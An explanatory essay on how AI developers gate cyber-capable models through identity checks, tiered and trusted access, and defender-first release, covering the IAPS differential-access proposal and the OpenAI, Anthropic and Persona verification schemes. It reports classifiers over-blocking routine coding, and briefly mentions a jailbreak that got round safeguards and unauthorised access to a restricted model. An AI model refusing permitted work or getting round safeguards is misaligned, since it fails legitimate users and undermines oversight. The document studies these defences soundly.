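# Identity verification, tiered access and defender-first release of powerful AI

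## Why developers ask who the user is

Companies that build powerful AI models increasingly decide what a model will do based on who is asking. Identity verification means checking documents, a live selfie or official registers to confirm that a person or organisation is who it claims to be. A company may ask for a passport, for example, before it unlocks certain kinds of work. Tiered access gives users who meet stricter conditions more capable models or fewer restrictions. Trusted access lets vetted users, such as professionals, do work that a model refuses for others. Defender-first release gives a model to people who protect computer systems before it is generally available. Most of the examples from 2025 and 2026 come from cybersecurity, and a few from biology.

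Developers ask who the user is because a legitimate user and a criminal can send the same request. Suppose someone asks a model to write a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, for a known flaw in a common web server. The user might be a penetration tester, a specialist whom a bank has hired to attack its systems and report the weak points, or a criminal who plans to rob the same bank. A good answer would be identical in both cases. Only the tester has a contract with the bank, and the text of the request doesn't show whether one exists.

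Security professionals call this kind of ability dual-use because it can be used for both defence and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a milder example: a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could be a first step towards fixing the code or breaking into a system. In a post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, published after 1 July 2026, Anthropic classes exploit writing as "high-risk dual use", along with most of the daily work of penetration testers. The company says legitimate and harmful uses can be told apart only by who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It expected to block the whole class on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

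### What safeguards can read in a request

Developers use two main kinds of safeguards. They train the model itself to refuse some requests, such as requests for help stealing passwords. They also run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check the exchange and block it when the request or the answer looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an additional, slower safeguard, in which the company reviews patterns of use for abuse that the others missed.

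Harmful and harmless requests can look alike, so a classifier will block some harmless ones and allow some harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately errs on the side of caution and blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained another classifier that, by its own account, stops the technique in over 99% of cases. This also led to more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes meeting such a block while using Anthropic's coding tool, applying for verification, and getting approval for dual-use security work a few days later. This is one person's experience, but verification schemes are supposed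 to work this way.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to who is asking and proposes basing refusals on the technical substance of a request. It scores requests on five dimensions: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack is, how technically complex the task is, how much defenders would gain, and how often legitimate users can be expected to ask. The paper is right that stated intent is poor evidence, because anyone can type "this is an authorised test". Reading the content carefully would also prevent many refusals of routine tasks that only sound alarming.

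Judging requests by content alone doesn't help much when someone asks for an exploit. The exploit would be very useful to both attackers and defenders, and a rule based only on content must give the tester and the criminal the same answer. Verification adds evidence from outside the text. In practice, developers combine the two approaches, since some content stays off limits no matter how well they know the customer. For example, Anthropic prohibits help with evading security software, though it acknowledges that defenders regularly do this in their own tests.

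### From a flaw to an installed patch

The stakes of answering a question about a software flaw depend on what stage the flaw has reached. It begins as a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets someone do what its makers never intended. Someone who knows about the mistake still needs an exploit to use it, and writing one can take considerable skill. To fix the mistake, the software's maintainers write a patch, which is a corrected version of the faulty code. Then everyone who runs the software has to install it. A hospital may need to test the patch first and find an hour when it can switch the system off, and some machines never get the update. Each machine remains open to attack until it is patched, even though the flaw has officially been fixed.

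Security researchers manage this sequence through a custom called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainers and agrees to keep quiet while they prepare a patch. The finder publishes the flaw once the patch is out or a deadline, often around 90 days, has passed. The deadline stops maintainers from putting off the report indefinitely.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and work back to the flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that people can sometimes build exploits from public reports or patches, and gives this as its reason for blocking automatic exploit writing on Fable 5 while permitting a good deal of vulnerability finding. It also cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. That view seems generally sound to me only where patches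 reach machines reasonably quickly.

The exploit in the opening example uses a known flaw, so a patch probably exists and some of the bank's servers probably lack it. The tester and the criminal both want to find those servers, the tester in order to show the bank which ones they are. A capable model can help people find flaws, write patches and write exploits faster, but it can do less to speed up patching at a hospital that has to wait for scheduled maintenance. That delay is the main argument for giving defenders a model first, an idea that a 2025 proposal developed as "differential access". The defenders' head start is the time between when they get a capability and when attackers get an equivalent one.

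### What a gate can check

Banks have the longest experience of vetting customers at scale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes know-your-customer practice, or KYC, as verifying clients' identity and intent before giving them access to sensitive services, and traces it to the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing. In banking, this roughly means establishing who the customer is, assessing what they do and how risky it is, and then monitoring the account. However, a bank can only infer a customer's intent. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets a more modest aim for AI: someone identifiable is accountable for the use of a capable model, that use is recorded, and there is a way to intervene.

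Identity is the easiest thing to check. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated 6 October 2026, tells individual applicants to have a physical government photo ID ready and says they may need to take a live selfie. This ties an account to a person the company can ban. Someone could still steal a verified account, so OpenAI requires individual members of its trusted-access scheme to use a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in. It gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply. Neither measure shows what the account's owner plans to do, and a criminal may have valid ID.

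Anthropic asks organisations for a legal name, an address and a business registration number. These establish that a company exists, but not that it is more than a front or that every employee is honest. Anthropic also considers whether a customer might pass the capability on, and whether someone could force the customer to give access.

Evidence of a user's profession is more informative. For its more permissive tiers, Anthropic accepts evidence such as testing accreditations, professional certificates and public credit for discovering flaws. A small testing firm without the stronger credentials needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. These are decent evidence of skill and a track record, but the same skill is just as useful for breaking into systems, and a talented newcomer may have none of these credentials.

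Authorisation comes closest to distinguishing the tester from the criminal. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, in an undated version that covers the model GPT-5.5, counts dual-use work as abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation or exceeds it. A well-meaning tester who moves from the bank's servers to a supplier's without permission would therefore be in breach. Anthropic asks companies with their own attack-testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But this confirmation is a general promise about future tests, so it does not show Anthropic whose server a particular exploit will hit.

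Developers can also look at a customer's conduct over time. If a customer who claimed to test banks spends the week on water utilities, the developer has a reason to review that customer again, which requires records. But a security team's prompts may reveal its employer's unrepaired flaws, and the team would rather nobody else stored them. Some customers therefore want zero data retention, which means the developer keeps no record of prompts and outputs and can't review them later. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers zero data retention as an option. OpenAI does not include this option in trusted access. Anthropic requires retention in its verification programme, except for organisations that already hold an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models.

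Even a full record may not show what a user intends. Tom's Guide, citing the New York Times, reports in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* that Anthropic cut off several users whose activity looked close to bioweapons work, without knowing whether they meant to make a weapon. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse.

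All of these checks work only if the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that make up the trained model), so its developer cannot control who runs it, and users can retrain it to remove refusals. Once an open-weight model can write the exploit, restricting access to another developer's model mostly inconveniences the tester.

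### A screening example

An identity check that makes mistakes can still be worth having, depending on how much damage one successful attacker can do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people ask for access and 100 of them are malicious. The check passes 80% of the legitimate applicants and 10% of the malicious ones, so it admits 79,920 legitimate users and 10 attackers and rejects 19,980 legitimate users and 90 attackers. The share of attackers falls from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 8,000 people admitted, but more than 99% of the people rejected are legitimate.

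The table gives the net result of three policies at three levels of harm. The net result is one unit of benefit for each legitimate user who gets access, minus the harm that each admitted attacker does.

| Harm per admitted attacker | Admit everyone | Verify | Admit no one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 units | 94,900 | 79,420 | 0 |
| 1,000 units | −100 | 69,920 | 0 |
| 10,000 units | −900,100 | −20,080 | 0 |

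Verification provides 19,980 fewer units of benefit than admitting everyone but stops 90 attackers, so it is better if each attacker can do more than 222 units of harm. It provides 79,920 more units of benefit than admitting no one but lets in 10 attackers, so it is better only if each attacker can do less than 7,992 units of harm. Between those figures, verification is the best of the three policies. Above 7,992, admitting no one is better, even though verification stops 90% of attackers.

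The calculation overstates how much harm verification prevents, because the attackers who pass are unlikely to be typical. A well-funded group can register a company, wait a year and hire people with certificates. If the ten who pass would have done half of the hundred attackers' total harm, verification is the best policy only when the average harm per attacker is between about 400 and 1,600 units. The calculation also overstates what people lose by failing verification, since they can still use the ordinary model and lose only part of their unit.

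Developers should also count only the harm a model adds beyond what an attacker could do with existing tools. Anthropic applies this principle in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. In its example, a jailbroken model discovers Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The discovery would be serious if no other tool could find the flaw at the time, but the same output rates zero today because every scanner detects it. The right policy for a capability can therefore change within months, even if the model and its access controls stay the same.

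### Earlier ways of limiting access

Developers were holding models back before they began checking users' identities. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, so it withheld that model and published a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and called this approach staged release. Meanwhile, selected research partners studied the larger versions. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and in November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while conceding that motivated actors could build such models without its help. Staged release controlled when each size of model came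 out, but it put no lasting limit on who could use GPT-2 or for what, because anyone could download each version once it was out. A planned delay could also be cut short by a leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its makers first offered it as a hosted service. Today's defender-first releases also use delay to gain time, but the developer chooses the early users by their role and normally keeps the weights.

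Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers should keep a model on their own servers and let people use it remotely. He reasoned that handing over files works badly for dual-use technology because no part of the information enables only good uses, recipients can pass it on, and the developer can never take it back. Structured access combines controls on who may use the model and for what purpose, among other limits on use, with controls that stop users from modifying or copying the model to escape those limits. Shevlane classed GPT-2's release as selective disclosure because it lacked the second kind of control. His main example of structured access was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an online interface, sorting proposed applications into generally safe, forbidden and case-by-case. He also foresaw tiers for different kinds of user. Today's access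 programmes are structured access in his sense, with much more emphasis on who the user is. OpenAI, through Trusted Access for Cyber (now part of its Daybreak programme), and Anthropic, through the three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, check customers' identity and professional use, then loosen the safeguards for those who pass.

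## The 2025 proposal for differential access

In May 2025, before the largest of today's access programmes existed, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed differential access in *Asymmetry by Design*. The strategy uses limits like Shevlane's to shape access to advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Shaun Ee, Christopher Covino, Jam Kraprayoon, Joe O'Brien and colleagues wrote the proposal with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models.

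The 2025 proposal criticized developers for looking at the harm a capability could do but rarely working out which defenders could safely use it. Such a developer might block exploit writing for everyone, including a contractor who needs it to test a water company's systems. Under differential access, the developer's job includes getting the tool to that contractor. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) say they and their colleagues coined the term and meant something broader than early or tiered access. The "differential" is the gap between attackers and defenders, which they want society to make as wide as possible in defenders' favor.

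### Three approaches for three levels of risk

Promote Access is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer opens the model widely, possibly by publishing its weights, and may offer grants, discounts or early access to encourage particular defenders to use it. In 2025 the authors thought this approach suited much of the available AI. Models have since become far better at finding and exploiting flaws, so fewer leading models would qualify today.

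Manage Access is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer vets users and gives different groups different permissions. In the proposal's example, major operating-system makers and security vendors get a model with minimal safeguards, which they could use to automate an entire attack. Smaller security firms and researchers can ask for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real, but not for a detailed plan to attack a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary model. The scheme is complicated to run, and slow vetting can delay legitimate defenders.

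Deny by Default is for models with the highest-risk capabilities, such as letting a small criminal group attack with the skill of a nation state, or finding and exploiting flaws too quickly for coordinated disclosure to work. Despite the name, a few carefully vetted defenders still get access. In the most extreme version, only the developer and governments use the model, but IAPS still wants them to look for ways to pass on the benefits.

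### How the proposal grades defenders

A developer must also decide which defenders to prioritise. IAPS grades them on maturity and criticality. Maturity combines how well an organisation protects itself with how readily it could adopt a new AI tool. Criticality is how much others depend on the organisation, because its software is widely used or because it runs an essential service such as a power grid.

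Keystone defenders, which include Apple, Microsoft, large cloud companies, major security vendors and government cyber agencies, score high on both criticality and maturity. Fixing a flaw in an operating system protects everyone who installs the update, so a few keystone defenders can protect a very large number of people. Low-maturity critical actors, such as many energy and water operators, matter just as much but lack the staff or equipment to adopt the tools. The proposal gives both groups access first. Next are lower-criticality force multipliers, such as independent researchers and universities, who don't run critical systems themselves but can quickly find flaws in other people's.

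This ranking is in some tension with the proposal's strong recommendation to give advanced capabilities only to defenders who meet baseline standards of security, compliance and capacity to adopt the tools. Low-maturity critical actors are supposed to be a top priority, but many would fail that test. The proposal gets around the problem by directing much of the help to their suppliers, such as the firms that make industrial control equipment or monitor a utility's network.

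Operators of critical infrastructure may also need a different kind of tool, one that finds unsafe settings. The proposal reviews five attacks or campaigns against such infrastructure, including the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel network. In all five, unsafe settings were a bigger problem than flaws in the software. Colonial Pipeline had a remote-access connection that didn't require a second login check. A model that finds deep flaws in code would have been little help, but a simple tool that flagged the missing check might have prevented the attack.

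### Four example schemes

The authors describe four schemes that developers could adapt. They present them as illustrations and don't recommend one over the others.

| Scheme | Approach | Who gets access | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerator for critical infrastructure | Promote Access | Many energy-sector security vendors and startups | Early access, higher usage limits and government help with testing products |
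| B. Dual-use authorisation for researchers | Manage Access | Many vetted independent researchers and academics | Exploit writing and flaw finding that filters block for other users |
| C. Rapid response force | Manage Access | A smaller, trusted group of keystone defenders | Models for finding flaws before software is released, patching faster and detecting intruders |
| D. Adversarial testing as a service | Deny by Default | Very few direct users, perhaps only a government | Defenders receive simulated attacks and reports of flaws, but cannot use the model |

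In Scheme D, the most unusual, an organisation with a very capable model could offer to test many defenders' systems by imitating a nation-state attacker, without letting the defenders operate the model. Few people can run such tests, which can take a skilled human team weeks or months. However, the defenders would have to give the organisation access to sensitive systems. If it were an intelligence agency, they might reasonably worry that it would keep some of the flaws it found secret for its own use.

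The identity-based programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic most resemble Scheme B. Ee and Kraprayoon compare Scheme C with Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a small group of organisations in April 2026. Because the group was so small, Glasswing also comes close to Deny by Default. They note that three Glasswing partners, Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, were among the keystone defenders they had named a year earlier.

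### One model and three applicants

The proposal also gives developers a six-step procedure. Suppose a developer has trained a model that finds complex flaws in large programs and writes exploits for them. A browser maker, a rural hospital and a researcher who works alone on open-source software all want to use it.

The developer starts by assessing the model's capabilities. IAPS suggests a scale from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced nation state. If the model scores 4, or expert level, at finding flaws but only 2 at staying hidden during an attack, the developer treats it as a 4 because the highest score counts. The developer should also allow for other people making the model more capable, which they can often do at low cost by connecting it to new tools.

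In the second step, the developer sets a goal, in this case removing serious flaws from widely used software before attackers find them. A broader goal, such as "improve cybersecurity", would justify giving the model to almost anyone. The narrower goal already favours the browser maker and the researcher over the hospital, which writes little software of its own and mostly installs other people's fixes.

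Then the developer grades the applicants. The browser maker is a keystone defender. The researcher is a force multiplier, but some of the baseline standards make little sense for one person, who has no compliance department and no record of handling security incidents. A history of responsibly reported flaws would be better evidence. The hospital is harder to place because its patients depend on it, but the proposal also counts market share, global reach and number of users, and a rural hospital would score poorly on all three. If the developer decides that the hospital is critical, the hospital counts as a low-maturity critical actor.

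In the fourth step, the developer chooses Manage Access because the model has expert-level ability, and Deny by Default is meant for roughly nation-state-level ability. The developer places the browser maker in the top tier and the researcher in the middle one.

The fifth step covers strategy, meaning how each applicant will benefit. The browser maker gets the model first. The proposal suggests a 90-day window, modelled on coordinated disclosure, in which major software companies could search their own systems. The researcher gets access later, perhaps at a discount. Instead of giving the hospital the model, the developer gives access to the security company that monitors the hospital's network, and that company builds a tool to list the hospital's devices and flag unsafe settings.

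Technical controls come last. The browser maker's engineers log in with hardware keys, and the model refuses few of their requests, but the developer monitors what they do. A classifier lets the researcher request a proof-of-concept exploit but blocks a plan to attack a particular company. The hospital has no login to the model, so an attacker can't reach the model by stealing a hospital password.

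The result could change with the next model. If that model scored 5 or 6, the researcher would probably lose access first, since independent researchers are numerous and hard to oversee. The hospital might never notice the change, but it has to test and install more updates as the browser maker fixes more flaws.

### What the controls require

Some of the necessary technology, such as hardware keys and usage limits, existed in 2025. Unlocking one dangerous skill for one group of users is harder. General limits, such as usage caps, also hinder defensive work. Classifiers can be more precise, but jailbreaks can defeat them. The proposal also suggests giving defenders a narrow version of the model that lacks dangerous skills in other fields, such as biology, and calls for more research on this. Linder and colleagues suggest combining their content-based scores with levels of user verification,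 so that a developer could give some users a partial answer instead of a refusal. They don't expect tiered access to eliminate the risk of misuse.

A developer that vets applicants may have a conflict of interest when the applicant is a competitor, so the proposal suggests that an independent body could accredit users.

The authors hope that privacy technology, such as analysing data while it stays encrypted, could help reconcile monitoring with defenders' confidentiality. They also point out that developers have a commercial reason to monitor less. A developer that insists on keeping records could lose security customers to a rival that does not.

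### The offensive overhang

The main argument for giving defenders access is that blocking everyone creates an "offensive overhang". Attackers can still use open-weight models slightly behind the best ones, steal a model, or build their own if they work for a state with enough resources. If defenders lack equivalent tools in the meantime, organisations become more vulnerable even though the developer has prevented misuse of its own model.

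The authors acknowledge that restrictions can't fully stop these attackers, and note that Chinese intelligence services, for example, might develop their own capabilities. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that most assessments expect China to have comparable models within a year, if it doesn't have them already. This supports giving defenders access, but it also weakens the case for restricting anyone, because restrictions that the most dangerous attackers can get around mainly stop less capable ones.

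In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026), Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, says the best case for restrictions is that they can slow the spread of advanced hacking skills. Elite state hackers already have these skills, but a capable model could give similar ones to many more people. She argues that in practice restrictions hurt defenders more, because defenders are short of time, staff and money. She compares the restrictions to the 1990s export controls on encryption, which she says mostly delayed defenders. Baloo's company sells to defenders and she offers no measurements, but the proposal has none either. Whether restrictions help depends on how many attackers they delay, for how long, and what defenders fix in that time.

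There is now some evidence on the last of these. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared companies in Glasswing with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms excluded. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese companies, and took no longer to fix reported flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Mosk takes this as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did.

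However, the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the exploited share fell only because the companies disclosed many more flaws. The study is good evidence that access helped defenders find more flaws without causing more attacks, but weaker evidence that it prevented attacks. Anthropic also didn't choose the companies at random, and Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the patches.

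Mosk found that outside researchers, who did not have access to Mythos, shifted their work to different companies' code. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. This is fairly encouraging for a scheme that starts with keystone defenders, because the researchers moved to software that the model had not yet searched.

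The overhang argument is less convincing for a hospital. A hospital is weak because it lacks people who could use the model, and permission to use it would not change that.

### Stated limits and outside criticism

The proposal acknowledges several limits. Security researchers have long valued openness, partly because more people looking at code can find more mistakes, and may resent a system that favours large organisations. The proposal also judges a model's danger by its skill, without working out in detail who would attack whom and how. In some cases, older measures such as a second login check or writing safer software will do more good than AI. The proposal leaves open whether favouring certain companies could break competition law and how attackers would respond.

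Attackers are likely to respond by targeting the chosen defenders. The 2025 proposal warned that anyone with special access would become a valuable target, and Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Each additional partner adds people who can defend systems, but also adds places from which someone can steal access.

Critics have also questioned who gets to choose. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that limiting access to a small closed group means that few benefit and that the benefits depend on a company's private decisions. It prefers broader access for verified defenders. The 2025 proposal asks developers to explain how they choose but gives nobody the power to require an explanation. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026) warned of a global gap,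 with most countries shut out of the most capable cyber models. The proposal's criteria make this likely, since they favour companies with a large market share and count ties to adversarial countries against an applicant. The R Street Institute, another think tank, disputes that tiers are the best strategy, arguing that AI has not changed the basic task of finding and patching flaws before attackers use them.

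### From access to protection

The follow-up work from IAPS gives governments a much larger role. In IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, Covino and Ee ask the US government to test models, fund defensive research and help critical organisations adopt the results. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber important steps, but say both programmes concentrate on finding flaws and do too little for operators who can't easily patch them. A hospital that runs all day, for example, needs to know which flaws are urgent and what it can do when it can't install a fix. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so many of the organisations that need help can't afford to use it constantly.

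Ee and Kraprayoon use the term "trailing-edge organisations" for hospitals, utilities and port authorities that run important systems but have long underspent on security. Many managed despite this because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that this protection may disappear because most stages of an attack used to need skilled people, and AI that replaces them could make attacks far more common.

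Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. It would first decide which defenders need help most urgently, starting with services such as energy and water and with software that many sectors share. Developers, security companies and national laboratories would then turn general models into tools that work in a particular setting. An American programme called UPGRADE is already spending more than $40 million on this kind of work for hospitals, and one of its teams is building a digital copy of a hospital's systems for safe testing. Finally, engineers would go to the organisations to help install the tools.

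This is a more realistic plan for the rural hospital than giving it a login to a powerful model, but it may be too slow. Ee and Kraprayoon say that training skilled security staff could take years, while open-weight models have trailed the best models by only about eight months.

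## Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2025, a month before IAPS published its proposal, OpenAI began asking some developers to show government ID. The check applied to organisations that use OpenAI's API, the interface through which a company's software sends requests to a model. Those that passed received "Verified Organization" status, which gave them access to OpenAI's most advanced models. The check was much cruder than the ones IAPS had in mind, because OpenAI wanted to know who its customers were but did not try to work out which of them were defenders.

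In a statement quoted by Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI said it required identity checks because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. It wanted to reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to other developers. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* speculates about other motives, including keeping out developers from hostile countries, enforcing usage limits and protecting the models from intellectual property theft.

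Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, someone at the organisation needed a government ID from a country that OpenAI supported, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI also warned that some organisations would not qualify, as Singh reported in Business Standard at the time.

*OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the most detailed account of what unverified developers lost. OpenAI sorts API customers into five usage tiers, mainly by how much they have spent. Users reported that unverified customers in the lower three tiers could not use the new reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Those in the top two tiers could use both models but could not see summaries of the models' reasoning or stream o3's answers word by word. Unverified developers also had no access to the image generator gpt-image-1.

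It would be odd to withhold reasoning summaries if the only worry were dangerous requests, since the customer still gets the answer. A rival could use the summaries to train a model to imitate o3. This gives some support to Forrester's guess about intellectual property, although OpenAI's statement did not mention copying.

OpenAI has since made the rules longer and stricter. Its help page *API Organization Verification* separates business verification from identity verification, and a product may require either or both. Advertisers, for example, need only the business check. For that check, a company gives its legal name, address and intended use of OpenAI, and possibly a tax or registration number and official documents. OpenAI may compare these with public registers and screen the company for legal and other risks.

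A person can now verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block someone who tries to verify more. Under the 2025 rule, a consultant who runs three small companies could have verified all three within about six months. Now she can verify one and must find someone else to verify each of the others. The limit inconveniences her, but it also makes it harder for one person to accumulate verified accounts.

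OpenAI rejects digital IDs, scans and photocopies. It says that nobody can manually override a result and that it will not explain a decision further. A customer who fails the check keeps the access they already had. OpenAI had these rules in place by August 2026 and had not changed them by October.

### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic introduced ID checks for its chatbot Claude in April 2026, using the vendor Persona. By then, OpenAI had been checking API customers for a year and was already using Persona to check the ages of some ChatGPT users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) called Claude's checks a first for a major AI chatbot, which is true only in a narrow sense given OpenAI's earlier checks.

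Anthropic has described the trigger for a check in several ways. Its help page *Identity verification on Claude* states that users may see a request when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons. In April a spokesperson quoted in Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* gave a narrower account, saying that the checks applied to a small number of cases in which activity looked fraudulent or abusive. In June another spokesperson, Thariq Shihipar, said they affected a "small subset" of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that he described the check as a way for these users to appeal instead of losing their accounts.

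The help page better describes what a user should expect. It covers people who have done nothing suspicious, such as a security professional who applies for fewer restrictions. Anthropic has not published a list of the capabilities that trigger a check or said how many people it has asked to verify their identity.

To verify their identity with Anthropic, an individual needs a physical government photo ID and a phone with a camera, since Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. In June 2026, Anthropic accepted selfies from a computer's webcam, but by autumn its rules mentioned only phones. It had also added a check for organisations, whose representatives give the organisation's registration details as well as their own ID.

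Persona collects and holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic says it does not copy them to its own systems, but its staff can open them through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic is legally the "data controller", meaning it decides how the personal data is used and how long it is kept. A user who wants to know why Persona still has their passport photo should ask Anthropic.

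On 8 June 2026, according to PPC Land, Anthropic published a new version of its privacy policy that covers identity checks. It took effect on 8 July and has a new section on verification data. The Next Web reports that this data includes facial geometry templates, which are measurements that software uses to compare faces. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits these changes to the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max). Business customers and developers who use the API have separate terms.

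At Anthropic, someone who fails the check because of a problem such as a blurry photo can try again several times and then contact the company through a help form. Someone banned after the check can appeal to Anthropic's Safeguards team. At launch, the reasons for such bans included underage use and opening an account from an unsupported location, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. An ID can show the applicant's age and may hint at their location, so an honest applicant with a valid passport can pass the check and still lose the account.

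### A document-and-selfie check, step by step

The two companies' checks are similar because Persona runs both. For an individual, the process is roughly as follows.

1. The user starts from a prompt in their OpenAI or Claude account, which sends them to Persona. In April 2025 some OpenAI customers found that they first had to add a payment card, even if they had already bought credit.
2. The user photographs the physical ID. Persona reads the details and looks for problems such as an expired date or an altered document.
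3. Persona compares the details with other information that the user has supplied. It can also check them against official records, such as those of the agency that issued a driving licence, if the AI company has chosen that option.
4. If the company asks for a selfie, the user takes one or more with the camera. Persona's software tests whether it is looking at a live person, which should catch someone holding up a photograph, and compares the face with the picture on the ID.
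5. Persona passes on the results, and the AI company decides what to do with them. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, says his staff do not make these decisions for any customer.

Anthropic told users at launch that its identity check typically takes less than five minutes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*.

OpenAI also uses Persona for a separate check against sanctions lists, public lists of people and organisations that American companies may not do business with. In *the watchers, pt. 2*, the security researcher vmfunc (2026) used public records of website certificates to trace this service to November 2023, well over a year before OpenAI announced its ID checks. Song replied that the service compares only a name, birth date and country with the lists, stores nothing and uses no facial data. He said such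 screening is common among large companies, including those outside finance.

### What a passed check proves

A passed check is decent evidence that a live person who resembles the photo on a genuine-looking ID was in front of the camera that day. It does not show the person's profession or intent, so the penetration tester and the criminal from the opening example could both pass.

The check also doesn't establish who will use the account afterwards. At a company with 40 engineers, one can verify the organisation and the other 39 can then send requests through the API. OpenAI may ask for evidence that the first engineer was authorised to do this, but it learns nothing about the others from that evidence. A verified user can also lend, sell or lose control of an account.

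An ID check is more useful for enforcing a ban. Someone who opens accounts with throwaway email addresses can replace a banned account in minutes, but replacing a verified one requires another person's face and ID. The check may also deter people who would break the rules only while anonymous. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's check was a "baby step" and that companies have a false sense of security if they think a lock on the front door is enough. Her comment is a fair warning against relying on ID checks alone, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does.

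### Persona and the data it holds

The most common objection is that users must give a passport and a face scan to a company they did not choose. If the scan is stolen, they cannot change their face as they would a password. Anthropic replies that it asks for the minimum it needs, does not train its models on identity data or share it for marketing, and uses it only to confirm who someone is. That last promise is a little too broad, because Anthropic's contract with Persona, as described in April 2026, also let Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention, and both companies may have to hand data over in response to a valid legal demand.

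Persona became the focus of these worries in February 2026, before Anthropic announced its checks. On 16 February, vmfunc and two other researchers reported finding 2,456 files of Persona's source code on a publicly accessible server. The server's web address suggested government work, and the code described 269 possible checks, including comparing a user's face with politicians' faces. Many readers took this to mean that Persona ran all 269 checks on everyone and passed the results to the authorities.

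Persona says the files contained no customer data. Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, says in *Post-incident review* that an engineer had set up the server as a test and left on a feature that makes website code easier to read. Anyone who visits Persona's website already downloads the same code in a compressed form. Persona took the server offline 24 minutes after its security team learned of the report. Harris concedes that the company had no clear rule against leaving such files open and that its engineers had thought too little about how the exposure would look. In a correction to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), Persona added that no customer uses all 269 checks and that the company does not work with any federal agency.

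The two sides largely agree about whether data leaked, since the researchers had not claimed to find anyone's passport. They differ on how much outsiders can know about what Persona does with the data it collects. After ten emails with Song, vmfunc counted 18 questions, of which Song had answered six fully and three in part. The unanswered questions included how often the software wrongly flags a selfie as fake and whether Persona had assessed its compliance with an Illinois law on biometric data. That law allows penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and Facebook settled a case under it for $650 million in 2021.

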